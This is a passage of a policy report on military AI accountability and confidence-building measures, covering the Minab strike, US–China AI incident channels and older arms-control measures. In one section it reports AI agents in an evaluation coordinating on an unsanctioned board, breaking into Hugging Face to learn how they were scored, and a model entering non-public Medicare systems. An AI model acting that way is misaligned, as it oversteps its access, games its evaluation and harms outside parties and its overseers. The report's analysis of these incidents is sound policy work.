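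Before the war, staff entered the site and other candidates into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. The system cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. American forces attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for extra checks. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site beforehand.

Accounts differ on how the software handled the old data. Bloomberg's sources said that some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, although it isn't clear why. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". These accounts could both be true if the sources meant different software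 or different parts of the same system. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

Palantir, which built Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These additions suggest that software could have helped to catch this kind of error, though they don't prove that Maven malfunctioned.

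In March, Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a part. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. However, according to the Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

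The table sets the main open questions against the disclosures that could have answered them.

| Question | What the public knows | Disclosure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| What was Maven's part in choosing the site? | Unnamed officials say it recommended the site for the first day | A list of AI tasks for its general role, an incident report for this target |
| Was Maven meant to catch old records? | Some users thought so, and Palantir says this was not its responsibility | A list of AI tasks and the testing standards |
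| Did anyone see a warning and ignore it? | CNN's sources say yes | An incident report that draws on the system's records |
| Who approved the attack, and after what checks? | Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision | An incident report |
| How often does Maven recommend a wrong target? | Old figures on recognising objects | Test results that include outdated records |

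A published strategy would have answered none of these questions, and the policy on human judgment wouldn't have helped much. If Petraeus is right, a person decided to attack, so the military could have followed a rule requiring human judgment and still destroyed a school. A legal review would probably also have missed the problem, because lawyers reviewing a weapon check whether an army can use it lawfully, not whether a particular address in a database is out of date.

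Even the test results would have needed careful interpretation, because the 60 per cent figure measures how well Maven recognises objects in images. The more serious problem at Minab was a false label on a real building, which a system that recognised every object correctly could still have passed on. A relevant test would have given Maven old records that included some schools and clinics, then counted how many of those it recommended as targets.

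The incident report would answer the most questions, and it seems to exist. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months by September. Members of Congress have tried hard to get it:

- In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role Maven and other AI tools had played.
- In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
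- In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections and have promised to investigate Hegseth's handling of the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). Congress may therefore see the findings in 2027, though the public may not.

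The families in Minab have had to rely on others for information. Airwars spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead by name, including 26 members of the school's staff, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. A frank report would give the families an official explanation and perhaps a basis for a claim. It could also help Iran's government judge whether the United States attacked the school by mistake or on purpose.

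The Pentagon can fairly argue that it needs time to investigate and that some details would help Iran while the fighting continues. Those reasons might justify removing the names of intelligence sources or the exact software settings, but they are poor reasons to withhold who checked the target and whether anyone overrode a warning. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the United States for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Under a 90-day deadline like Lorvia's, the report would have been due at the end of May.

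Minab also reveals a gap in the list of eight disclosures, which cover the technology and the rules for using it but not the people who check its output. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. A yearly count of the people who do this checking would reveal almost nothing about how Maven works. Had the Pentagon published it before the war, Congress could have asked how one person would check a thousand targets in a day.

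## Which measures have been proposed to prevent AI accidents and crises between states?

The chatbot's false report about nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship nearly led the United States to use force against a nuclear-armed rival. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that the report had circulated across the US military in spring 2026. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. It did not go ahead.

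A published policy or a declaration like Lorvia's gives other governments information in calm times. Researchers and officials have also proposed measures for crises, when a government has hours, or sometimes minutes, to decide whether a machine's alarming behaviour was deliberate.

### Where the proposals came from

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that Cold War confidence-building measures could be one model for managing the risks of military AI. In January 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea into a list of measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They were concerned about AI's broad effects on warfare, the limits of machine learning, and particular missions such as nuclear operations. CNAS (2021)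 held a discussion of the subject that March and based the case for such measures on all countries' shared interest in not starting a war by accident.

Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR then mapped the risks of military AI in papers from 2022 and 2023, as a basis for choosing measures. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its participants also wanted hotlines, but added measures that suit companies, such as sharing incident reports, documenting models and watermarking AI-generated content. They pointed out that most developers of these models are not governments, so governments could not carry out all the measures alone.

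Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore whether Horowitz and Scharre's idea of an incidents agreement was feasible. It also describes a workshop with experts from governments, armed forces and AI companies. One participant thought that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than in all the time before. That may be an exaggeration, but it suggests that little detailed work had been done.

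The table sets out how the main proposals would work.

| Measure | Trigger | Who tells whom | Misunderstanding it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point or hotline | A system does something that looks hostile | The owner's duty officers tell the other state's | Taking a fault for an order |
| Advance notice | A planned test or exercise | The organiser tells its neighbours | Taking practice for preparation to attack |
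| Incidents agreement | Ships or aircraft of two states meet | Commanders and remote operators signal to each other | Taking clumsy movement for aggression |
| Marking | Another vessel or aircraft comes near | A light or radio signal informs anyone in range | Taking silence for defiance |
| Closed area | An autonomous system enters | The state that finds it tells the owner | Taking a lost machine for a patrol |
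| Shared testing standards | A new system nears deployment | Test engineers tell each other | Assuming that a rival's machines are reckless |
| Nuclear pledge | None, because it is a standing promise | Leaders tell each other and the public | Fearing that software could order a launch |

### Hotlines and advance notice

A contact point is a named, staffed office that other governments can reach. A hotline is a dedicated line between two such offices. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a Chinese-American military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang is particularly worried about automated exchanges between computer networks. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone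 understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

"Still under investigation" may be the most useful of these messages because an official can truthfully send it within a minute, long before engineers know the cause.

Hotlines only work if someone answers in time, and a crisis between automated systems could be over in minutes. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

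The two governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on the messages beforehand. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the United States and Russia, whose staff exchange short messages in a fixed format around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks such a format would also force governments to consider technical and organisational questions in advance. Leaders could then allow a duty officer to send the first message without asking them. It is unclear whether Beijing would delegate even that much.

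A warning can also be false, because a government that deliberately probes a rival's defences has an incentive to call the probe a malfunction. Warnings are therefore more useful if they include something the other side can check, such as a promise that the sender's drones will turn back within two minutes.

A hotline would probably have done little in the case of the Chinese ship. The Americans did not know they had a fault to report, and had they asked Beijing about the cargo, they would have expected a denial whether or not the report was true. A better check inside the US military would have been a more practical protection. Argüello wants incident channels to cover near misses too, which would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the error afterwards.

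Advance notice applies to events that a government plans. An army that wants to fly 200 drones near a border could tell its neighbour a week earlier where and when they will fly, whether they will carry weapons, and what they will do if they lose contact. The size of an exercise is a sensible trigger for notice when it involves soldiers and tanks. Size is a less suitable trigger for software, because an overnight update can change how drones behave even when no vehicles move, and no army will announce every update. States might instead require notice the first time a new autonomous system operates within a certain distance of another state's forces.

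Once neighbours expect advance notice of tests, a harmless test that somebody forgot to announce can look more suspicious than it would have before.

### Rules for machines that meet

The proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules for encounters between their navies. An agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft might set a minimum distance, forbid them from aiming weapons at other vessels, and specify what they do when they lose contact.

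It would also have to settle who answers when another ship radios an uncrewed boat. A captain who meets a crewed warship can call its bridge and ask what the ship is doing, but a call to an uncrewed boat has to reach an operator who may be 1,000 kilometres away and watching eleven other boats.

Software makes some rules easier to keep. A navy cannot be sure that every officer will respect a minimum distance, but it can program the distance into all its boats. However, rivals will know the rule too. If every boat turns away at 500 metres, a fishing crew could drive the whole group out of a strait by sailing straight at it. A navy could prevent this by keeping some of its boats' reactions secret, but that would make them less predictable, and predictability is part of the rule's purpose.

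Markings would show other crews that nobody is on board. Otherwise, a captain who radios warnings to an uncrewed boat might mistake its silence for defiance. The level of autonomy is harder to show, because remote-controlled and autonomous boats can look identical, and the same boat may switch between the two modes several times a day. A signal meaning "nobody aboard, operator on this frequency" would be more useful than one showing the level of autonomy, and easier to keep accurate.

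The main objection to marking uncrewed vehicles is that it could invite attacks, since commanders may be more willing to fire on a machine than on a crew. This has some benefit if the alternative is killing people by mistake. Markings also depend on honesty, and if one navy marked a crewed boat as uncrewed, everyone else would have a reason to distrust them. Few militaries would keep their markings on in a war, so this is mainly a peacetime measure.

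States could also close certain areas to autonomous systems, such as a disputed strait or the waters around a nuclear submarine base. If one appeared there, its owner would have to explain whether it was lost or in breach of the agreement.

Deciding what the ban covers is the hard part. A crewed destroyer may have a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. If the gun counts as an autonomous system, many modern warships could not enter the area, and if it doesn't, the ban covers little more than drones. Governments also often want drones most where an accident would be most dangerous, because they would rather not send a crew there.

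### Shared testing standards

Shared standards are meant to make accidents rarer. Engineers from rival armies could compare how they test a system's reaction to jamming, a broken sensor or a lost connection, then agree on tests that every system should pass before it operates near foreign forces.

This kind of help can make a rival's weapons more reliable, so armies will be selective about giving it. Standards for safe failure are a more promising start than standards for accuracy, because both sides gain when a drone stops straying across borders, while only its owner gains when it gets better at finding targets in fog.

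The United States and China may begin with the more general step of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects them to do so, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The models are mostly companies' products, not weapons, but armies increasingly use them too.

### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

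Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the United States and China reached their agreements of autumn 2026, called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The Chinese-American pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 joint paper by Britain, France and the United States also covers the critical steps that inform that decision. Britain has separately promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems, but this promise leaves open how much of the preparatory work software may do. France's main public commitment is the one in the joint paper.

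Jiang warns that China and the United States could use the same language to justify different levels of autonomy, and wants them to define "meaningful human control" together. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, also cited by AsiaOne, considers the 2024 affirmation an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

*Resolution 80/23* demands more than the Chinese-American pledge, but most nuclear-armed states voted against it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that a country has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces if it is confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that expects a first strike to destroy its missiles or kill its leaders has more reason to let software prepare its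 retaliation. If so, a pledge is least reassuring when it comes from a government with a small or vulnerable arsenal, and other states might do more to prevent automation by making that government feel secure than by obtaining a pledge.

Some newer proposals concern attacks on nuclear systems. Jiang wants to forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and to add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

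### The Chinese-American alert channel

The hotline has progressed furthest since 2021. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Leaving them out probably made the proposal easier to accept.

Less than a week later, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel. The White House said it was for "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign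 a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an American naval drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, both arrangements might apply, and neither government has explained which it would use.

As of mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a technical event could still look like an attack.

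The threshold for sending an alert is difficult to choose. If it is too low, duty officers will receive so many alerts about minor intrusions that they may miss a serious one. If it is so high that an alert comes only once every two years, the alert itself could cause alarm. Regular test messages would help with the second problem, because staff would get used to hearing from each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to begin any major military operation without a human. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is more general, reporting that Xi called on both countries to guard against security risks and keep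 AI under human control.

If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear pledge. But "involved" is at least as vague as "in control", and "major" does not exclude a small autonomous attack, which could still start a crisis.

UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told reporters in October that the alert proposal was an example of concerns about AI being shared across geopolitical blocs, ABC News reported. The agreement is consistent with the American position that states should discuss military AI outside the UN. But it could be fragile. The Asia Society notes that an earlier AI dialogue the two governments opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Neither government appears to have announced that the new channel is working.

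The other measures on the 2021 list (notice of AI tests, the incidents agreement, markings and closed areas) all seem to remain proposals.

### A drone turns towards a ship

Suppose state A flies unarmed survey drones over international waters where a frigate from state B is patrolling. After a faulty software update, one drone mistakes the frigate's radar for the beacon that should guide it home. It turns towards the ship from 18 kilometres away, at 60 metres a second. The captain plans to fire at any unidentified aircraft that comes within 6 kilometres, which the drone will do in 200 seconds.

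Without any of the measures, the captain sees an aircraft on a collision course and gets no answer by radio. Shooting it down is the sensible choice. The greater danger comes in the next hour, when state B may believe A tried to attack its ship, and A may believe B destroyed a harmless drone without provocation.

With the measures in place, A gave notice last week that six unarmed drones would survey the area, so the captain already has a likely explanation. The drone's radio signal shows that it has no crew and gives the operator's frequency. After 30 seconds, the operator notices the wrong heading and orders the drone back, without success. After 60 seconds, the operator calls the frigate to say that the drone is faulty and unarmed. The captain still has 140 seconds to decide.

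An incidents agreement might require any drone that loses contact to climb and circle, but that rule would not help here because this drone hasn't lost contact. A rule against approaching ships might also fail, because the faulty software would have to apply it. A shared testing standard could deal with this by requiring a separate device that lets the operator cut the engine.

A hotline between the two capitals is too slow for the first 200 seconds. The operator would have to tell a commander, who would tell the ministry. The ministry's duty officer would then call state B, where somebody would still have to reach the ship. The hotline is more useful in the following hour, when B's government is deciding whether to retaliate.

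The captain may shoot down the drone anyway, because the operator's call could be a trick. In the incidents agreement, A should therefore commit not to treat the loss of a stray machine as an attack. Over the next few days, A can ground the other five drones and send B the flight log, which B can compare with its own radar track. The log will not prove that the fault was accidental, but B could believe that it was, unless it was the third such fault in a month.

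### The break-in at Hugging Face

The armed force that owns the drone can explain what happened, but explaining is harder when an incident begins in a company. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

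No soldier gave an order, and both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so a military hotline had no part to play. But the same agents could have attacked a company elsewhere. Suppose that they had broken into a Chinese cloud provider that stores hospital records:

1. Chinese engineers see hundreds of coordinated intrusions from American data centres. Given the scale, they suspect a government.
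2. Beijing calls the US military, and the duty officer replies truthfully that American forces are not responsible. A government that had ordered the attack would give the same answer, and the officer has no idea what OpenAI is testing.
3. Officials in Washington try to find the source. If OpenAI has not noticed the break-in, or its lawyers are still discussing it, the officials have nothing to pass on.
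4. OpenAI reports the incident, and an official has to decide whether it is serious enough for an alert.
5. The alert tells Beijing which machines the attack is coming from and when OpenAI will shut them down. The Chinese company can block those machines, and if the intrusions stop on time, the explanation becomes more credible.

A military channel fails at the second step. The new AI incident channel suits this case better because, as Bessent described it, it is for reporting serious incidents involving either country's models, which could include those of private companies. It would still depend on the third step. Al-Sayed points out that the United States mostly relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and that some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported themselves.

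Al-Sayed therefore considers the nuclear model pointless without regulation of AI companies. That is a little too strong, since some companies already report incidents and the channel could also carry messages about military systems. But a legal duty to report within hours, and a person at each company who can stop a test at any time, would probably improve the channel more than better equipment would. Al-Sayed also worries that messages between governments could hide the developer's responsibility. A reporting law could reduce that risk by requiring a public account later.

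An accident of this kind could have very serious consequences because civilian networks may be connected to military ones, including those used for nuclear command, and the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. Sisson's rule that only humans may start a cyberattack on such systems would not prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not decided to attack anyone.

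OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally and was unlikely to mistake this for an attack, but it is not part of the Chinese-American channel, and neither are the other 190 members of the UN. The US government could use the UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents to reach many of these countries, provided that OpenAI told it first.

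## How well have older confidence-building measures worked?

The UN's directory of cyber contacts is one of the newest of many confidence-building measures. Governments designed most of them for tanks, ships and laboratories. Seven of these measures have records worth comparing. It is usually easy to count the states that take part in a measure but much harder to tell what it achieved, because success means that a collision or a war didn't happen. High participation alone proves little, since a government can send in an almost empty form every year.

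### Arms sales and military budgets

The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991. Iraq had bought so many foreign weapons before it invaded Kuwait that governments wanted earlier warning of the next build-up. Each year, states report how many tanks, armoured vehicles, large guns, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles they imported or exported. They may also report the weapons they already hold and those they buy from domestic manufacturers. A sale should appear in both the seller's and the buyer's reports, so each report is a partial check on the other.

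Participation in the register peaked at 126 states in the early 2000s and had fallen by more than half by the late 2010s. China stopped reporting in 1998 to protest the United States' listing of arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. Most Arab governments have long avoided taking part, partly because the register leaves out nuclear weapons and so, in their view, hides Israel's main advantage. In 2025 the First Committee adopted its text on the register by 149 votes to none, with 25 abstentions. The United Nations voting record shows that 19 of the abstaining states belong to the Arab League.

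The United States voted for that text. About two months later, on 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from the register and 65 other bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation and funding as far as the law allows.

The register has therefore lost the world's largest arms exporter. Buyers can still report their purchases from American companies, but some of the biggest buyers are among the Arab states that abstained. If Qatar doesn't report either, an American sale of fighter jets to Qatar will not appear in the register.

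It is hard to point to an arms build-up that the UN Register of Conventional Arms prevented. Its design also favours countries with large arms industries, which can expand their forces without importing anything. Reporting has at least become easier, because parties to the Arms Trade Treaty can let the UN reuse the yearly report they already write for that treaty. About three in five of the parties that reported in 2025 allowed this.

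The UN report on military expenditures is older and has worked no better. Since the early 1980s the UN has invited governments to report their defence spending each year on a standard form, with items such as personnel, operations and procurement, so that a sudden jump would stand out. Around 80 states did so in the best years of the early 2000s, and roughly half as many by the late 2010s. But many governments publish their budgets anyway, and SIPRI estimates the spending of most of the others, so the report adds least about open countries and relies on secretive ones to report honestly.

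Neither measure has met much open opposition. In 2025 the committee adopted the text on military expenditures without a vote, with China among the co-sponsors. But governments can support a reporting scheme in the committee every year without submitting reports themselves.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies has perhaps the best record of the seven. In the 1960s, each side's warships followed the other's at close range, and aircraft flew low over them. The American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

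Under the agreement, ships that watch the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and they use agreed signals to announce their intentions. The navies report incidents to each other through their attachés, and officers meet every year to review the complaints.

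The negotiators did not set the fixed minimum distance that the Soviet side had wanted. They also did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, or require either navy to reveal anything about its weapons. Both navies could continue to spy on each other, with less risk of killing their own sailors.

US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. The hardest test came in October 1973, when well over a hundred American and Soviet ships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The superpowers were arming opposite sides, and the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, but the two fleets neither collided nor fired on each other.

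This doesn't prove that the agreement was the cause, since both navies had also gained experience of meeting at sea and relations had improved by 1972. But the timing is consistent with the agreement having helped, and officers had a procedure for complaints that they had lacked before.

The agreement is less useful when a government wants a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the Americans' right to be there. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within about ten metres of the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, in what the US Navy described as a simulated attack. Washington had clear grounds to complain under the agreement, but the ship's crew still had to decide within seconds whether to fire.

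### The Vienna Document

European states have gone much further with exercises on land. They began in 1975 with voluntary notice of large manoeuvres, made notice and inspections compulsory in 1986, and have updated the arrangement several times as the Vienna Document. It covers the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Under the 2011 version, a state:

- gives 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks
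- invites observers if 13,000 or more troops take part
- accepts up to three inspections a year at short notice
- sends the others data on its forces every year
- answers within 48 hours if another state asks about unusual military activity.

For about two decades, officers routinely inspected each other's barracks and training grounds. But the rules left room for evasion. Russia relied heavily on surprise exercises, which are exempt from advance notice. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the level at which they would have had to invite observers, but NATO governments thought the true number was far higher.

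In February 2022, with Russian forces massed near its border, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain what the troops were doing. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed by the Vienna Document, and it invaded less than two weeks later. Since 2023 it has withheld the yearly military data the document requires.

The Vienna Document failed because Russia had no misunderstanding to clear up, not because the rules were vague or nobody could observe the tanks. Commercial satellites photographed them. Russia's refusal to answer was a warning, but governments that already had the satellite pictures learned little from it.

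### Biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a closer parallel to military AI, because a laboratory can serve both medicine and war. The treaty bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They expanded the list of subjects in 1991 and revised it in 2011.

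A government sends in its declaration by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a declaration now has six subjects:

1. research centres and laboratories, and national programmes of defence against biological weapons
2. outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins
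3. the publication of research results
4. laws and regulations
5. past offensive and defensive programmes
6. factories that make vaccines.

Suppose a government declares a military laboratory where 30 scientists grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. It accurately reports the laboratory's address, budget, floor area and published papers. Testing the vaccine requires a dangerous strain, equipment to grow it, and a chamber in which animals breathe in the spores, all of which a weapons programme would also need.

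The laboratory is legal because of its purpose. The treaty bans biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but allows work on protection. Another government can compare the declared building with satellite pictures and the declared papers with the journals, but neither shows what a ministry plans to do next year. Even a complete and accurate declaration therefore can't show intent. A declaration of the crop-sorting model, which an army could retrain to find vehicles, would have the same limit.

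Declarations can also be false. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the beginning while running a very large secret weapons programme. In 1991 governments added a section on past programmes to the form, and in 1992 Russia used it to acknowledge that offensive work had continued until that year. The exchange did not expose the programme, but it gave a new government an official place to admit to it.

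Participation rose from 17 declarations in 1987 to a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had submitted theirs for that year, so another record was likely. Participation kept growing even as relations between the major powers got much worse, whereas participation in the arms register fell.

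A state can tick a box to say that it has nothing to declare, or nothing new since last year, so the number of declarations doesn't measure their quality. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, name four limits: low participation, doubts about whether declarations are complete and accurate, very little analysis of them, and restricted access. According to the United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions*, each government decides whether the public may read its declaration, so outside scientists who might notice that a laboratory had been left out often can't check.

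The forms are also ageing. According to a United Nations transcript of a meeting in August 2025, governments had not changed them since 2011, before most laboratories had heard of CRISPR, the gene-editing method that has made some biological work much cheaper and easier. States disagree about how to improve the forms. In the CBW Events report *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), the analyst Richard Guthrie writes that shorter forms would take less effort but might be less valuable, while longer ones might put governments off. He also reports broad agreement that the declarations aren't detailed enough to judge whether a state complies with the treaty.

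In 2022, Russia alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, although both countries had taken part in the exchange for years. The UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. Russia has since suggested that governments should also declare military biomedical work they carry out in other countries. That could be a reasonable addition, but a government that thinks the existing declarations are false will probably not believe longer ones.

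The best evidence of a benefit is about effects inside governments. To fill in the forms, officials from the health, agriculture, defence and science ministries have to find out which laboratories their country has and who is responsible for them. Guthrie says many of these officials do not otherwise talk to each other about biological weapons. A government may therefore discover a gap in its own controls, even if nobody abroad reads the declaration.

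This practical work has continued despite political disagreement among the parties. CBW Events reports that their yearly meeting in December 2025 dealt only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position. South Africa, speaking for the African parties, warned that avoiding substantive issues could reduce confidence in the treaty.

### The directory of cyber contacts

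UN members took a simpler approach to digital security by setting up a directory, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical official whom other governments can contact about a serious incident. Around 120 states had joined by October 2025, according to the Singaporean chair of the UN working group, Burhan Gafoor, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025). That is 62 per cent of UN members after 17 months, whereas the biological declarations took 37 years to reach a similar share of their treaty's parties.

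The comparison is a little unfair, because naming two officials takes an afternoon and a biological declaration can take weeks. But it suggests how much participation depends on the effort required.

The directory also avoids the hardest part of the dual-use problem because it does not list states' software. Such a list would reveal little about a state's intentions, since a program that a bank uses to search for weaknesses in its own network can also help an attacker break into someone else's. A government can join the directory without describing its cyber forces and can ask another state about an attack without first proving who carried it out.

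UN staff regularly send test messages to check that the contacts respond, and they organise exercises in which officials practise handling an incident. Most of the older measures are tested less. Still, the tests can only show whether a contact is reachable when there is no crisis, not whether that person will be allowed to give a useful answer when the other government suspects an attack.

The directory is one of eight voluntary measures, which also include sharing national policies and exchanging advice on protecting power grids and other essential services. Gafoor told the committee that capacity-building is itself a confidence-building measure. This makes sense because a contact who can't read a network log has little to tell a worried neighbouring country. The American memorandum of January 2026 works against capacity-building, because its list includes the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise,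 which coordinates such training, though it does not mention the directory.

There is no good public evidence yet that the directory has defused a crisis. The nearest example involves an older channel, a line that the United States and Russia set up in 2013 for cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering with the coming election. The message arrived, and American officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day. But Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails, and it is not publicly known whether the warning changed Russia's plans.

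### Outer space

In 2013 a group of government experts agreed on voluntary measures for space. They recommended that states publish their space policies, give notice of launches and of manoeuvres that could cause a collision, warn others when a large object will fall to Earth out of control, and invite visitors to launch sites. In 2023 the UN Disarmament Commission adopted further recommendations on putting such measures into practice.

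States do not report on these measures in one place, so there is no yearly count like the one for biological declarations. The record is uneven. Many governments announce launches, which also protects their own aircraft and satellites. But in November 2021 Russia, a leading sponsor of the General Assembly's text on transparency in space, destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile without warning others beforehand. Astronauts on the International Space Station had to take shelter from the debris.

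Good radar can track a satellite's movements but can't show the reason for them. A spacecraft that can approach another to repair it could also be used to damage it. New Zealand told the First Committee in 2025 that the dual-use nature of many space systems left important questions about definitions and verification unresolved.

### How the First Committee votes on these measures

The committee readily supports confidence-building when AI is not involved, as its results from 2025 show.

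| Text | Result | Who objected or abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building in regions and subregions | No vote | Nobody asked for a vote |
| Military expenditures | No vote | Nobody asked for a vote |
| Transparency in armaments, including the register | 149-0-25 | Mostly Arab states abstained |
| Transparency and confidence-building in space | 169-3-2 | Israel, Ukraine and the United States against, Argentina and Palau abstaining |
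| Responsible behaviour in space | 165-7-2 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia against, India and Pakistan abstaining |

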